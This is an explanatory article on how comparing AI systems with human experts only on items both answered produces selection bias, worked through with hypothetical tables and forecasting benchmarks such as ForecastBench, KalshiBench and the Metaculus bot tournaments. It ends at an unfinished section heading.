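# Selection effects when AI and human performance are compared only on items both answered

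## What a comparison on shared items measures

Researchers who compare an AI system with human experts usually give both the same kind of work, such as forecasting elections, diagnosing patients or reviewing contracts, then score the answers and report who did better. The two sides seldom answer everything. Experts are expensive and have time for only part of the material, people skip questions outside their field, and AI systems refuse some requests and fail to complete others. Researchers commonly handle these gaps by comparing the two sides only on the items both answered.

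Comparing AI and humans only on items both answered is fair in one respect, since neither side can look better merely because it had easier questions. But the shared items may poorly represent the work that the conclusion is about, and then even a careful comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion about which side performs better. This is a selection effect, and it also occurs in polling when the people who answer the phone differ from those who don't.

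### Terms

An item is a question, case or task with a scorable answer. The target set is all the items that a performance claim applies to. If a company claims that its system diagnoses skin cancer better than dermatologists do, the target set is the patients dermatologists see, and the photographs in the company's test are only a sample of it. The overlap set is the items that both the AI and the humans answered and that researchers could score. A participant's coverage is the share of items offered to that participant that it answered. Abstention is not answering an offered item, whether by choice, refusal or technical failure. The human baseline is the human result that researchers compare with the AI's.

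*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much smaller the overlap set can be than the set the models answered. Every two weeks, the test draws 1,000 questions about future events for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Half are ordinary yes-or-no questions, and half are combinations, which ask how likely it is that two events both happen, that one happens without the other, and so on. The human baseline used 200 of the ordinary questions and no combinations, because expert forecasters are expensive. People forecast all 200, so human coverage was complete, but the overlap set was a fifth of what the models answered. In the 2024 results, superforecasters (people with a top record in forecasting tournaments) beat the best model on ordinary questions, but this comparison provides no evidence about combinations.

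For each shared item, the paired difference d is the AI's score minus the human's. Selection bias is the gap between the average d on the overlap set and its average on the target set.

### Scoring a forecast

For a diagnosis, the score may be 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Forecasters state probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Suppose an AI gives rain tomorrow a chance of 80% and a human gives it 60%. If it rains, the AI scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the human scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The paired difference, the AI's score minus the human's, is −0.12, which favours the AI. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and the difference of 0.28 favours the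 human.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice today's. Brier also worked out the score of a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another and always states the long-run frequency. If it rains on three days in ten, that forecaster gets 0.42 on the old scale, or 0.21 on today's. A forecaster who always says 5% about an event that happens one time in twenty gets 0.0475 on today's scale. That looks far better than 0.21, although neither forecaster has any skill at telling the occasions apart.

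### Why researchers restrict the comparison to shared items

Scores on different items are hard to compare. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain that when some epidemic forecasts are missing, raw scores are not directly comparable because the forecast targets differ in scale and difficulty. Their software compares each pair of forecasters only on the targets both forecast. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) scored combinations of COVID-19 models, but the combinations did not all have forecasts for the same dates. The error score they used tends to be lower when infections are few, so a combination with forecasts mainly for quiet weeks would have looked good for that reason alone. They therefore compared each pair on shared dates.

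Comparisons between people and models can also be limited to shared items. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, one of the computer models had forecasts of deaths only from 14 December 2020, and the researchers scored everyone's death forecasts from that date on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says people should have not only the same tasks as the AI but also the same instructions, response format and tools.

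The logic is simple subtraction. Suppose each side's score on an item equals its general skill minus the difficulty of the item:

AI score = AI skill − difficulty

human score = human skill − difficulty

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the difficulty term and leaves AI skill minus human skill. That difference is the same on every item, so any overlap set will give the right answer, however unusual its items.

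Pairing also reduces noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that when two models agree to some extent on which questions are easy and which are hard, computing the difference between them question by question makes it less uncertain. Miller's formula implies that pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5 (the paper's worked example gives a third because of an arithmetic error). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally because it adds precision without requiring more data. The same algebra applies to a human and a model. However, Miller assumes that the questions are random draws from a larger pool. A narrow confidence interval around a paired difference therefore applies only to the pool that the shared questions resemble, and does not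 account for items that people or systems tended not to answer.

### What does not cancel

Skill minus difficulty is too simple a picture. Some items are hard for people and easy for a machine, and others are the reverse. A better description of the paired difference has a further term:

d = (AI skill − human skill) + the AI's particular advantage on this item

Subtracting one side's score from the other's on each item removes the difficulty they share, but not any advantage one side has on that particular item. If that advantage is related to whether both sides answered the item, the average difference over the shared items will misstate the average over all items. Becker and colleagues say that using shared dates avoids the bias from incomplete overlap. It does avoid the part that comes from quiet weeks being easy for everyone, but if one combination of models were relatively stronger in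 quiet weeks, a set of mostly quiet shared dates would still overstate its relative performance.

A hypothetical example shows how large such an error can be. A target set has 1,000 items, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The AI is better on the routine items, and the human is better on the unusual ones.

| Type of item | Number | AI right | Human right | AI's lead | Answered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
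| Routine | 800 | 90% | 85% | +5 points | 400 |
| Unusual | 200 | 50% | 70% | −20 points | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 82% | 0 | 420 |

The AI and the human each get 820 items right over the whole target set. The AI gets 720 routine and 100 unusual items right, and the human gets 680 and 140. On the 420 shared items, the AI gets 370 right and the human 354, so the AI leads by 88.1% to 84.3%. This 3.8-point lead comes entirely from the mix of routine and unusual items in the shared set, even though every answer is scored correctly and every comparison is between two answers to the same item.

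Restricting the comparison to shared items can even increase the error here. Suppose that the AI answered all 1,000 items and the human only the 420. Comparing their raw averages would put the human ahead, 84.3% to 82%, an error of 2.3 points. Restricting the AI to the same 420 items would instead put the AI ahead, an error of 3.8 points.

### The selection-bias identity

Let R be 1 for an item in the overlap set and 0 for every other item in the target set. Then:

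**mean(d given R = 1) − mean(d) = Cov(R, d) / P(R = 1)**

The left side is the selection bias, which is the average paired difference on the shared items minus the average on all items. P(R = 1) is the share of the target set that is in the overlap set. Cov(R, d) is the covariance of R and d, which is the mean of R × d minus the mean of R times the mean of d. The covariance is positive if the AI tends to do relatively better on the items both sides answered, negative if it tends to do relatively worse on them, and zero if R and d are unrelated.

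The identity holds because multiplying d by R sets every item outside the overlap set to zero, so the average of d over the overlap set equals mean(R × d) / mean(R). Subtracting mean(d) and putting everything over mean(R) gives a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of R and d. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the identity for survey averages and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. It is exact and requires no assumptions about how items entered the sample, but it does require the recorded scores to be accurate.

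Economists use the same result when they ask whether an experiment on volunteers holds for everyone. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) discusses a Chinese call centre where about half the workers volunteered for a trial of working from home. The volunteers had longer commutes than the workforce as a whole, and people with long commutes may well gain more from staying at home. The error from applying the trial's result to all workers is the covariance between a weight for each worker's chance of taking part and the effect on that worker. The AI-human problem is the same, with items in place of workers and the paired difference in place of the effect.

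In the example, the mean of R × d is (400 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.016. The mean of d is zero, so the covariance is also 0.016. Dividing by 0.42 gives 0.038, the false lead of 3.8 points.

Now reverse the mix. Let both sides answer a tenth of the routine items and half of the unusual ones, 80 and 100 items. The AI gets 122 of the 180 right (67.8%) and the human 138 (76.7%), a human lead of 8.9 points that is just as false as the AI's lead was. The covariance has the same size as before with the opposite sign, but the bias is more than twice as large because the overlap set is smaller. Other mixes give other results:

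| Routine items shared | Unusual items shared | Cov(R, d) | P(R = 1) | Apparent AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | +0.016 | 0.42 | +3.8 points |
| 80 | 100 | −0.016 | 0.18 | −8.9 points |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | +0.040 | 0.80 | +5.0 points |

In the last row, both sides answered 80% of the target set, but the bias is larger than when both answered 42%, because the missing fifth is the part where the human is better. A large overlap set protects against this bias only if the items it leaves out resemble the items it contains.

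Meng rewrites the bias as the product of three factors: the correlation between R and the quantity of interest, a term that depends only on the share covered, and the spread of the quantity. Even a tiny correlation can make the estimate very inaccurate. From survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between being recorded in the data and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from about 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, is no more accurate than one based on a true random sample of about 400.

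More data of the same kind only makes the problem harder to see, or as Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the AI's and the human's mistakes in the 1,000-item example are independent within each type of item, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead on the 420 shared items runs from about −0.8 to +8.4 points. This interval includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant. If every count in the example were ten times larger, the interval on the 4,200 shared items would run from about 2.4 to 5.3 points, and the lead would be statistically significant even though the true difference is still zero.

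According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), choosing the sample by random draw keeps the correlation to the order of one over the square root of the size of the target set, or about 0.03 for 1,000 items. Without a random draw, the correlation may be larger. Researchers can't estimate it from the shared items alone, because the covariance also depends on d for the items that are not shared. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about the recorded cases in a survey.

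### Three kinds of missing data

How much the missing items distort the comparison depends on why they are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data, and statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data on that basis. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that authors had used "missing at random" inconsistently for decades, often citing Rubin for a definition he did not give. The plain definitions in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* are enough here.

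Items are **missing completely at random** when each has the same chance of being missing. This happens if organisers can pay experts for only 420 of the 1,000 items and choose the 420 by lot. On average the draw contains 336 routine and 84 unusual items, and the AI's expected lead is zero, which is the correct value. The result needs no correction, though it is less precise than one based on all 1,000 items. A plain average over the overlap set is safe in general only in this case.

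Items are **missing at random, given what the data record**, when the chance of being missing differs between groups of items, but the data show each item's group and every item within a group has the same chance. This can happen when experts answer only questions in their own field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to disclose whether they graded people only on questions matching their expertise. If a study recruits many virologists and few chemists, most items in the overlap set will be virology questions. As long as the study lists every item's field, and the questions the experts answered are typical of their field, an analyst can compute the AI's lead in each field and weight it by that field's share of the target set.

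In the 1,000-item example, the calculation is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, which removes the false lead. This reweighted estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on 20 unusual items. Reweighting also requires some shared items in every group. The people in Karger and colleagues' test answered no combination questions, so reweighting their other answers cannot provide a human baseline for those questions.

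Scores are **missing not at random** when their chance of being missing depends on something the data do not record, which may be the missing score itself. Abstention often works like this. Suppose the human in the example answers only the 400 routine items she feels most sure of. She gets 380 of them right, or 95%, and would have got 300 of the other 400. Her accuracy on all routine items is still 85%, and the AI's is 90% on both halves. The shared routine items therefore put her 5 points ahead, although she is 5 points behind on routine items as a whole. Reweighting by type does not help, because the selection happens within a type. It would give the human an 8-point lead on a target set where the two sides tie. Test makers can build in a similar dependence. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved, and human accuracy was 80.3% on the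 315 candidates and 90.8% on the 136 questions kept.

No analysis of the shared items can correct this last problem. The shared items alone cannot even show whether the data are missing at random or not at random, because that depends on the unseen answers. Analysts can look for outside information on why items went missing, or compute bounds, meaning the range of results that the missing answers could still produce. A study comparing human and computer forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland rescored all forecasts, including those of case numbers, over the later period for which every forecast existed, and the results stayed broadly the same. The rescoring could not show how one model would have done on deaths before 14 December, because it had no death forecasts from that period.

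## When humans and AI answer different shares of the questions

Researchers sometimes compare an AI system's score on one set of questions with a human score on another, without matching the questions. There may then be no questions that both answered, and the gap between the scores reflects differences in question difficulty as well as skill.

### Scores from different questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five language models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The questions all resolved in October and November 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.227. Nel writes that superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions, and concludes that the model is close to expert performance but short of it. The human range comes from *Superforecasting*,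 a book Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner published in 2015, so the human and model scores have no questions in common.

The choice of topics alone could have changed Nel's verdict. Claude scored 0.172 on elections, 0.187 on entertainment and 0.193 on sports. Its average over these topics, which make up 154 of the 300 questions, is 0.188, within the superforecaster range.

The human range may also be on a different scale; Nel does not say which. According to *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020), the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, whose research identified the superforecasters, use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. If the book's figures are on that scale, the range is 0.075 to 0.10 on Nel's scale, and the model is much further behind.

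The scores of some other models in the test have a separate problem. Nel asked for a yes or no answer and the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50% only once, so its figures were evidently its confidence in whichever answer it gave. Nel scored them as probabilities of yes, so a confident no counted as a confident yes. GPT-5.2's reported Brier score of 0.433 results largely from this mix-up and should not be compared with any human score.

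The data in Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, allowed a matched comparison. Lu tested 12 models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had paid ten people with strong forecasting records to answer 157 (47%) of them. Lu concludes that the experts did far better, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3.

Those two numbers are different statistics on different sets of questions. The experts' 0.0225 is their median score over 157 questions, and their mean is 0.1573. The figure for o3 appears to be a mean over all 334 questions. Lu asked o3 for five forecasts per question, and its score is almost the same whether they are combined by median (0.1352) or by mean (0.1362).

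A score of 0.0225 is what a forecaster gets for assigning an 85% probability to something that then happens. The experts did at least that well on half of the questions, but the median is unaffected by how badly they did on the rest. Their mean was 0.1573, so their scores on the worse half must have averaged at least 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%.

Lu also had a second, later set of 130 questions, of which the experts answered 41.

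| Question set | Experts' median | Experts' mean | o3's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.0225 (157 questions) | 0.1573 (157 questions) | 0.1352 (334 questions) |
| Later | 0.0196 (41 questions) | 0.1222 (41 questions) | 0.1375 (130 questions) |

On the main set, o3's mean score is 0.022 higher than the experts', and on the later set it is 0.015 lower. If the two sides' scores are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.021 and 0.035, so neither difference is statistically significant. Comparing means removes the experts' sixfold advantage, but it does not show that o3 was as good as they were, because their 157 questions may have been harder or easier than the other 177.

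A like-for-like comparison would average the paired differences between o3 and the experts on the experts' 157 questions. Lu does not report this average, and readers cannot tell from the published figures whether it would favour o3 or the experts.

Lu's other main claim, that o3 has overtaken the human crowd, has the same weakness, but here it favours the AI. Lu compares o3's score of 0.1352 with a crowd score of 0.149 that another study found on different questions. A third study found a crowd score of 0.121 on yet another set, which would put the crowd ahead. Lu acknowledges that scores on different question sets are not directly comparable, but still treats them as a rough guide.

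### Which questions people choose

Even when everyone gets the same list of questions, people may be free to choose which ones they answer. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, chose which questions to attempt, according to *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018). *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) analyses geopolitical forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 questions. A typical participant answered only a small subset, and each question had between 212 and 1,690 forecasters.

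Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. The Brier score reflects only the forecasts a person made, not which questions they chose. Merkle and colleagues extended a psychometric model, which estimates ability from test answers, to include the choice of questions, and compared it with a simpler model. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and the selection data helped to estimate ability beyond what the forecasts alone showed.

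If a human baseline pools every forecast that people submitted, the most active people count for more, and they are probably better than the average participant. An AI that loses to such a baseline may still beat most of the people who took part.

Good forecasters answer more questions, but people do not necessarily pick the questions they will do well on. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) tested this with novices recruited online in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*. In one experiment, 270 people each saw a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 geopolitical questions and had to forecast on three of them, so those with a menu of three had no choice. People with larger menus said they knew more about the topics they forecast on, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

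In the other experiment, all 307 participants received their three favourite questions, but some believed the assignment was random. This belief made no difference to accuracy either. But because everyone answered the questions they preferred, the experiment could only detect an effect of feeling free to choose.

Widmer and colleagues say that their experiments could have missed small effects, and that hour-long sessions with novices may not resemble a tournament lasting months. They also cite a 2018 study of general-knowledge questions in which crowds did better when people chose which questions to answer. People may know which facts they remember but not which events they can predict. An analyst therefore cannot take for granted whether letting people choose their questions makes human performance look better.

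### When an AI system does not answer

AI systems leave items unanswered for other reasons. In Lu's test, two DeepSeek models gave no answer to nine questions about China and Taiwan because of censorship in the company's own service. A diagnostic system may reject blurred photographs as ungradable. Software can also crash, run out of time or return output that the scoring program can't read.

A few missing answers can change a ranking. Nel's counts for the model Kimi-K2 add up to 292 answers instead of 300, and the paper does not explain the difference. Kimi-K2 ranked second with 196 right out of 292 (67.1%), Qwen3 ranked third with 197 right, and GPT-5.2 ranked fourth with 196 right out of 300 (65.3%). If the eight missing answers counted as wrong, Kimi-K2 would fall behind Qwen3 and tie with GPT-5.2.

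Some systems use selective prediction, which means they deliberately abstain unless their confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If the system tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, raising the threshold also lowers risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage across all thresholds.

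Suppose an AI and a human each answer the same 100 questions. The AI is very sure of 40 answers and gets 38 of them right. It is fairly sure of 30 and gets 24 right, and it guesses on the last 30 and gets 12 right. The human gets 38, 25 and 17 right in the same three groups.

| The AI answers when it is | Coverage | AI's risk | Human's error rate on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 40% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
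| At least fairly sure | 70% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Sure or guessing | 100% | 26.0% | 20.0% |

If the AI answers 70 questions and the human answers all 100, their raw error rates are 11.4% and 20%, so the AI appears far better. Comparing them only on the 70 shared questions removes this false lead and puts the human slightly ahead, but it still hides most of the human's six-point advantage over all 100 questions. With the strictest threshold, the two tie.

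The ranking of systems can change with how confident they must be to answer. Nel reports how often each model was wrong when its confidence exceeded 70%, 80% and 90%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the error rate fell from 27.1% to 23.1% and then 20.8%, while for Kimi-K2 it rose from 25.9% to 29.9% and then 31.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least accurate of the five models over the whole test but had the lowest error rate above 90% confidence, at 14.7%, so it would have ranked first on a test that let each model answer only when it was over 90% sure. These error rates cover only part of each model's answers and are imprecise.

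Models also differ greatly in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including refusals, as the news article *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, and found that the lower rate did not come with lower accuracy.

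Three hypothetical models illustrate how such a difference affects accuracy among answered questions. The first two have those rates and each get 60% of all questions right. The third gets 50% right and has a rate of 10%.

| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 60% | 36.8% | 3.2% | 62% |
| 51% | 60% | 20.4% | 19.6% | 75% |
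| 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 91% |

The second model has no more knowledge than the first, but its accuracy on the questions it answered is 13 points higher. The third has the least knowledge but the highest accuracy on this measure. An expert who answered every question and got 70% right would score higher than the first model but lower than the other two, despite getting more questions right than any of them.

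Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, with 79% of all questions answered correctly, but ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first for avoiding wrong guesses. The firm's overall index counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately, so a model cannot raise its accuracy score by declining hard questions.

### How scoring rules treat gaps

Anyone ranking participants who answered different sets of questions has to decide how to score missing answers. In a hypothetical tournament of 100 questions, Ann answers 60 with an average Brier score of 0.15, and Ben answers all 100 with an average of 0.18. The median participant scores 0.20 on every question.

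| Rule | Ann | Ben | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over answered questions | 0.15 | 0.18 | Ann |
| Enter a forecast of 50% for each gap | 0.19 | 0.18 | Ben |
| Enter the worst possible score for each gap | 0.49 | 0.18 | Ben |
| Average difference from the median, with 0 for each gap | −0.03 | −0.02 | Ann |
| Rank only those who answered at least 75% | unranked | 0.18 | Ben |

Ann is better than Ben over all 100 questions if she would have averaged below 0.225 on the 40 she skipped. None of the rules can establish whether she would have, and each one replaces the missing answers with an assumption.

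Filling in a 50% forecast for each unanswered question assumes that the participant would have known nothing, not even how common such events are. This penalizes skipped questions about rare events heavily, because always forecasting the long-run frequency would score far better than the Brier score of 0.25 assigned to each gap. The rule also helps participants whose forecasts score worse than 50% would. In Lu's main test, GPT-4o mini scored 0.2743, and under this rule it would have improved to 0.25 by answering nothing.

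Schuler and colleagues propose a score that gives the worst possible value to each day without a forecast. This encourages early forecasts, as they intend, because almost any forecast scores better than none. But the score is an implausible estimate of skill, because it treats a missing forecast as one that was certain and wrong.

They contrast it with the score used by Cultivate Labs, whose software runs several forecasting sites. That score multiplies a person's average gap to the median forecaster by the share of days on which the person had a forecast in place, and lower scores are better. In their example, two people give a 25% chance to an event that then happens, one for two days and the other only for the second day. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.25. The first ranks worse, so a weak forecaster gains by taking part less. If both had said 75%, they would score −0.5 and −0.25,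 and the first would rank better.

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs built around language models, and ranks them by the sum of their peer scores. A bot's peer score on a question is positive if its forecast was better than those of the other participants. A missed question counts as zero, as if the bot had matched the field. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. The bot futuresearch answered 51 questions with an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it ranked 41st. winstonBot answered 137 questions, also with a top-five average, and ranked 21st. The winner answered 288 questions and averaged 18.9 points. To match the winner's total on 51 questions, futuresearch would have needed an average of about 107.

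Metaculus ranks by total score because a high average on a few questions may be luck, and because the rule rewards bots for answering more questions. Those are good reasons to award prizes that way, but the resulting rank reflects coverage as well as accuracy. When bots are compared with people, the more accurate forecaster can therefore rank lower because it answered fewer questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions that Metaculus also gave to ten Pros, its paid panel of top forecasters. It finished behind all ten by total score but ahead of six by average score.

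### Ranks among the most active forecasters

Requiring entrants to answer a minimum share of the questions avoids filling gaps left by unanswered ones, but it changes who is in the comparison. Metaculus also holds a regular tournament for people, the Metaculus Cup, and enters its own bots in it. It has reported the bots' ranks both among all entrants and among those who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

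| Season | Model behind the bot | Rank among all entrants | Rank among the most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, the bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of the 54 most active. All 32 entrants who finished ahead of it were among those 54, so its rank was the same in both lists. A ranking by total score would produce this pattern, since people who answer a handful of questions can't build up a high total however accurate they are. The bot's lead over most of the other 1,076 entrants may therefore show only that it answered more questions.

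If Merkle and colleagues' finding holds here, people who answer most of the questions, like these 54, are better than average, so 33rd of 54 understates how the bot would do against an ordinary participant. That rank is better evidence about whether the bot matches committed forecasters, but the threshold does not ensure that they all answered the same questions. Two people who each answered 75% of the questions may have as few as half of the questions in common.

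## How the pool of forecasting questions is chosen

Even when AI and human forecasters answer every question on a list, the list itself is a selection. Most future events that people want forecasts of never become test questions, so a claim that AI forecasts better than experts seems to cover more than was tested. A question normally enters a comparison only if someone thought it worth asking, it had a yes-or-no form, its outcome became known in time, and people had already forecast on it.

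For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues started with 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. They dropped questions that were ill-defined, too personal or of niche interest and, on two of the platforms, questions with few forecasts or little trading. They ended up with 5,516 yes-or-no questions and tested their AI system on the newest 914.

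### Which side each filter favours

People post questions on topics that interest them, and researchers then prefer the more active questions. Karger and colleagues choose heavily traded platform questions for ForecastBench because these tend to be of higher quality. Such questions also attract many forecasts, whose average is usually more accurate than a single forecast, so choosing them probably favours people when the human baseline is a crowd. Popular topics get more news coverage, which helps an AI system that searches the news, but human forecasters can read the same news.

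Using yes-or-no questions can favour either the AI or the human forecasters. About 69% of the questions Halawi and colleagues collected were already yes-or-no, and the team split multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no ones. Splitting produces many questions whose answer is no. If ten candidates run for an office, asking whether each will win gives one yes and nine noes. Someone who knows nothing about the candidates can give each a 10% chance and get a Brier score of 0.09.

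Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that language models tended to guess that events would not happen. That guess takes no skill, but it is right for most questions in many forecasting datasets. A pool in which few questions resolve yes therefore overstates the skill of a model with this habit and lowers the score of one that avoids low probabilities, such as Halawi and colleagues' system.

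The size of the gap can also depend on which types of question are included. Karger and colleagues had no human answers to their combination questions, which ask about two events, so they assumed the events were independent and multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities for each. This probably understates how well people could do, but including these questions still widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054.

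Scoring only the questions that have resolved tends to leave the short-term ones. ForecastBench asks about some events up to ten years ahead, but its first results covered only forecasts up to 180 days ahead. Even questions from prediction platforms can take years to resolve. Of the 90 that superforecasters answered in July 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data.

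It is unclear whether short deadlines favour AI or humans. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, lists short feedback loops among AI's structural advantages. Halawi and colleagues, however, found that their system compared best with the crowd early in a question's life and fell behind as the deadline approached, perhaps because its forecasts stayed hedged after the evidence had become decisive. Selecting questions that resolved early can also give away answers, since "Will this happen by June?" resolves before June only if it happens.

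Requiring an existing human forecast leaves out questions that are too obscure or too numerous for people to answer. Karger and colleagues give models 1,000 questions and 24 hours so that nobody can do the work by hand. Superforecasters had nine days and started with 20 questions each. Comparing accuracy only on the questions people had time for gives an AI system no credit for answering the rest.

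The questions with human forecasts may also have little uncertainty left. Dominus reports that half of ForecastBench's platform questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If events priced at 97% happen 97% of the time, that price has an average Brier score of 0.029, which is the most that even perfect foresight could improve on it. A pool full of such questions gives good forecasters similar scores, and it favours the crowd over any system that hedges by forecasting closer to 50%.

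### ForecastBench's question types and boards

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has two types of question. Software writes data-series questions from templates and public databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people already bet or forecast.

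The 2024 question bank had 4,375 data-series questions and 2,060 market questions, not counting combinations. ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, supplied half of the bank, so Karger and colleagues aimed to draw equally from nine sources. According to Dominus, each round now has 250 questions of each type. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two types.

The overall gap depends on how the two question types are weighted. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without access to market prices trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 on data-series questions and by 0.059 on market questions. Weighting the types equally gives an overall gap of 0.040. But 422 of the 498 scored forecasts were on data-series questions, so counting every forecast equally would shrink the gap to 0.026. Either weighting can be appropriate, depending on which set of questions the comparison is meant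 to represent.

New submissions first appear on a preliminary board, which scores only data-series questions, once at least 225 of their questions have resolved. This typically takes about ten days. After 50 days they can appear on the tournament board, which scores both question types and allows tools, extra information and combinations of models. A separate baseline board covers models that did not see market prices.

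Since March 2026 the main score has been the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The underlying Brier scores are adjusted for question difficulty because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and current AI systems answer different questions.

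### The standings in April and July 2026

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the preliminary board. By 13 April, three of the four had fallen below it as more questions resolved. On the tournament board, the superforecasters led on both types of question, scoring 80.3 on market questions against 75.8 for the best AI.

Those two figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment describes the AI's error as about 50% larger, which compares squared errors. On the Brier Index, which is not squared, the shortfalls from a perfect score are 19.7 and 24.2, so the AI's is 23% larger.

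By July the AI systems had improved on both types of question. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that 17 submissions were ahead on the preliminary board. A system from Cassi AI had also become the first AI system to pass the superforecasters' median on market questions.

| Date in 2026 | Data-series questions (preliminary board) | Market questions (tournament board) |
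|---|---|---|
| 13 April | One AI model ahead of superforecasters | Superforecasters 80.3, best AI 75.8 |
| 16 July | 17 AI submissions ahead | Cassi AI's system and one anonymous submission ahead |
| 11 August | – | Cassi AI's system 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 |

In April, then, an accurate report could have put either side ahead, depending on which board it used. By July both types put AI ahead, but the evidence for that lead was much weaker than the count of 17 suggests. Developers can enter several versions of a system, and the company Torchcast held the top three places on the preliminary board. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Its test of equal accuracy for Cassi AI's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so it did not detect a difference between the system's accuracy and the superforecasters'.

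The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although their forecasts had not changed. The score also depends on the difficulty of the current question pool, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unlucky mix of market questions. Forecasters tend to do best relative to the market price when that price is near 50%, so a set with more of those questions could improve someone's standing. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool's mix of prices improved their Brier score by only 0.0006, too little to explain Cassi AI's lead of 0.0047. The check did not cover differences in subject or in how much judgment the questions required.

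### Whether the questions are the ones decision-makers ask

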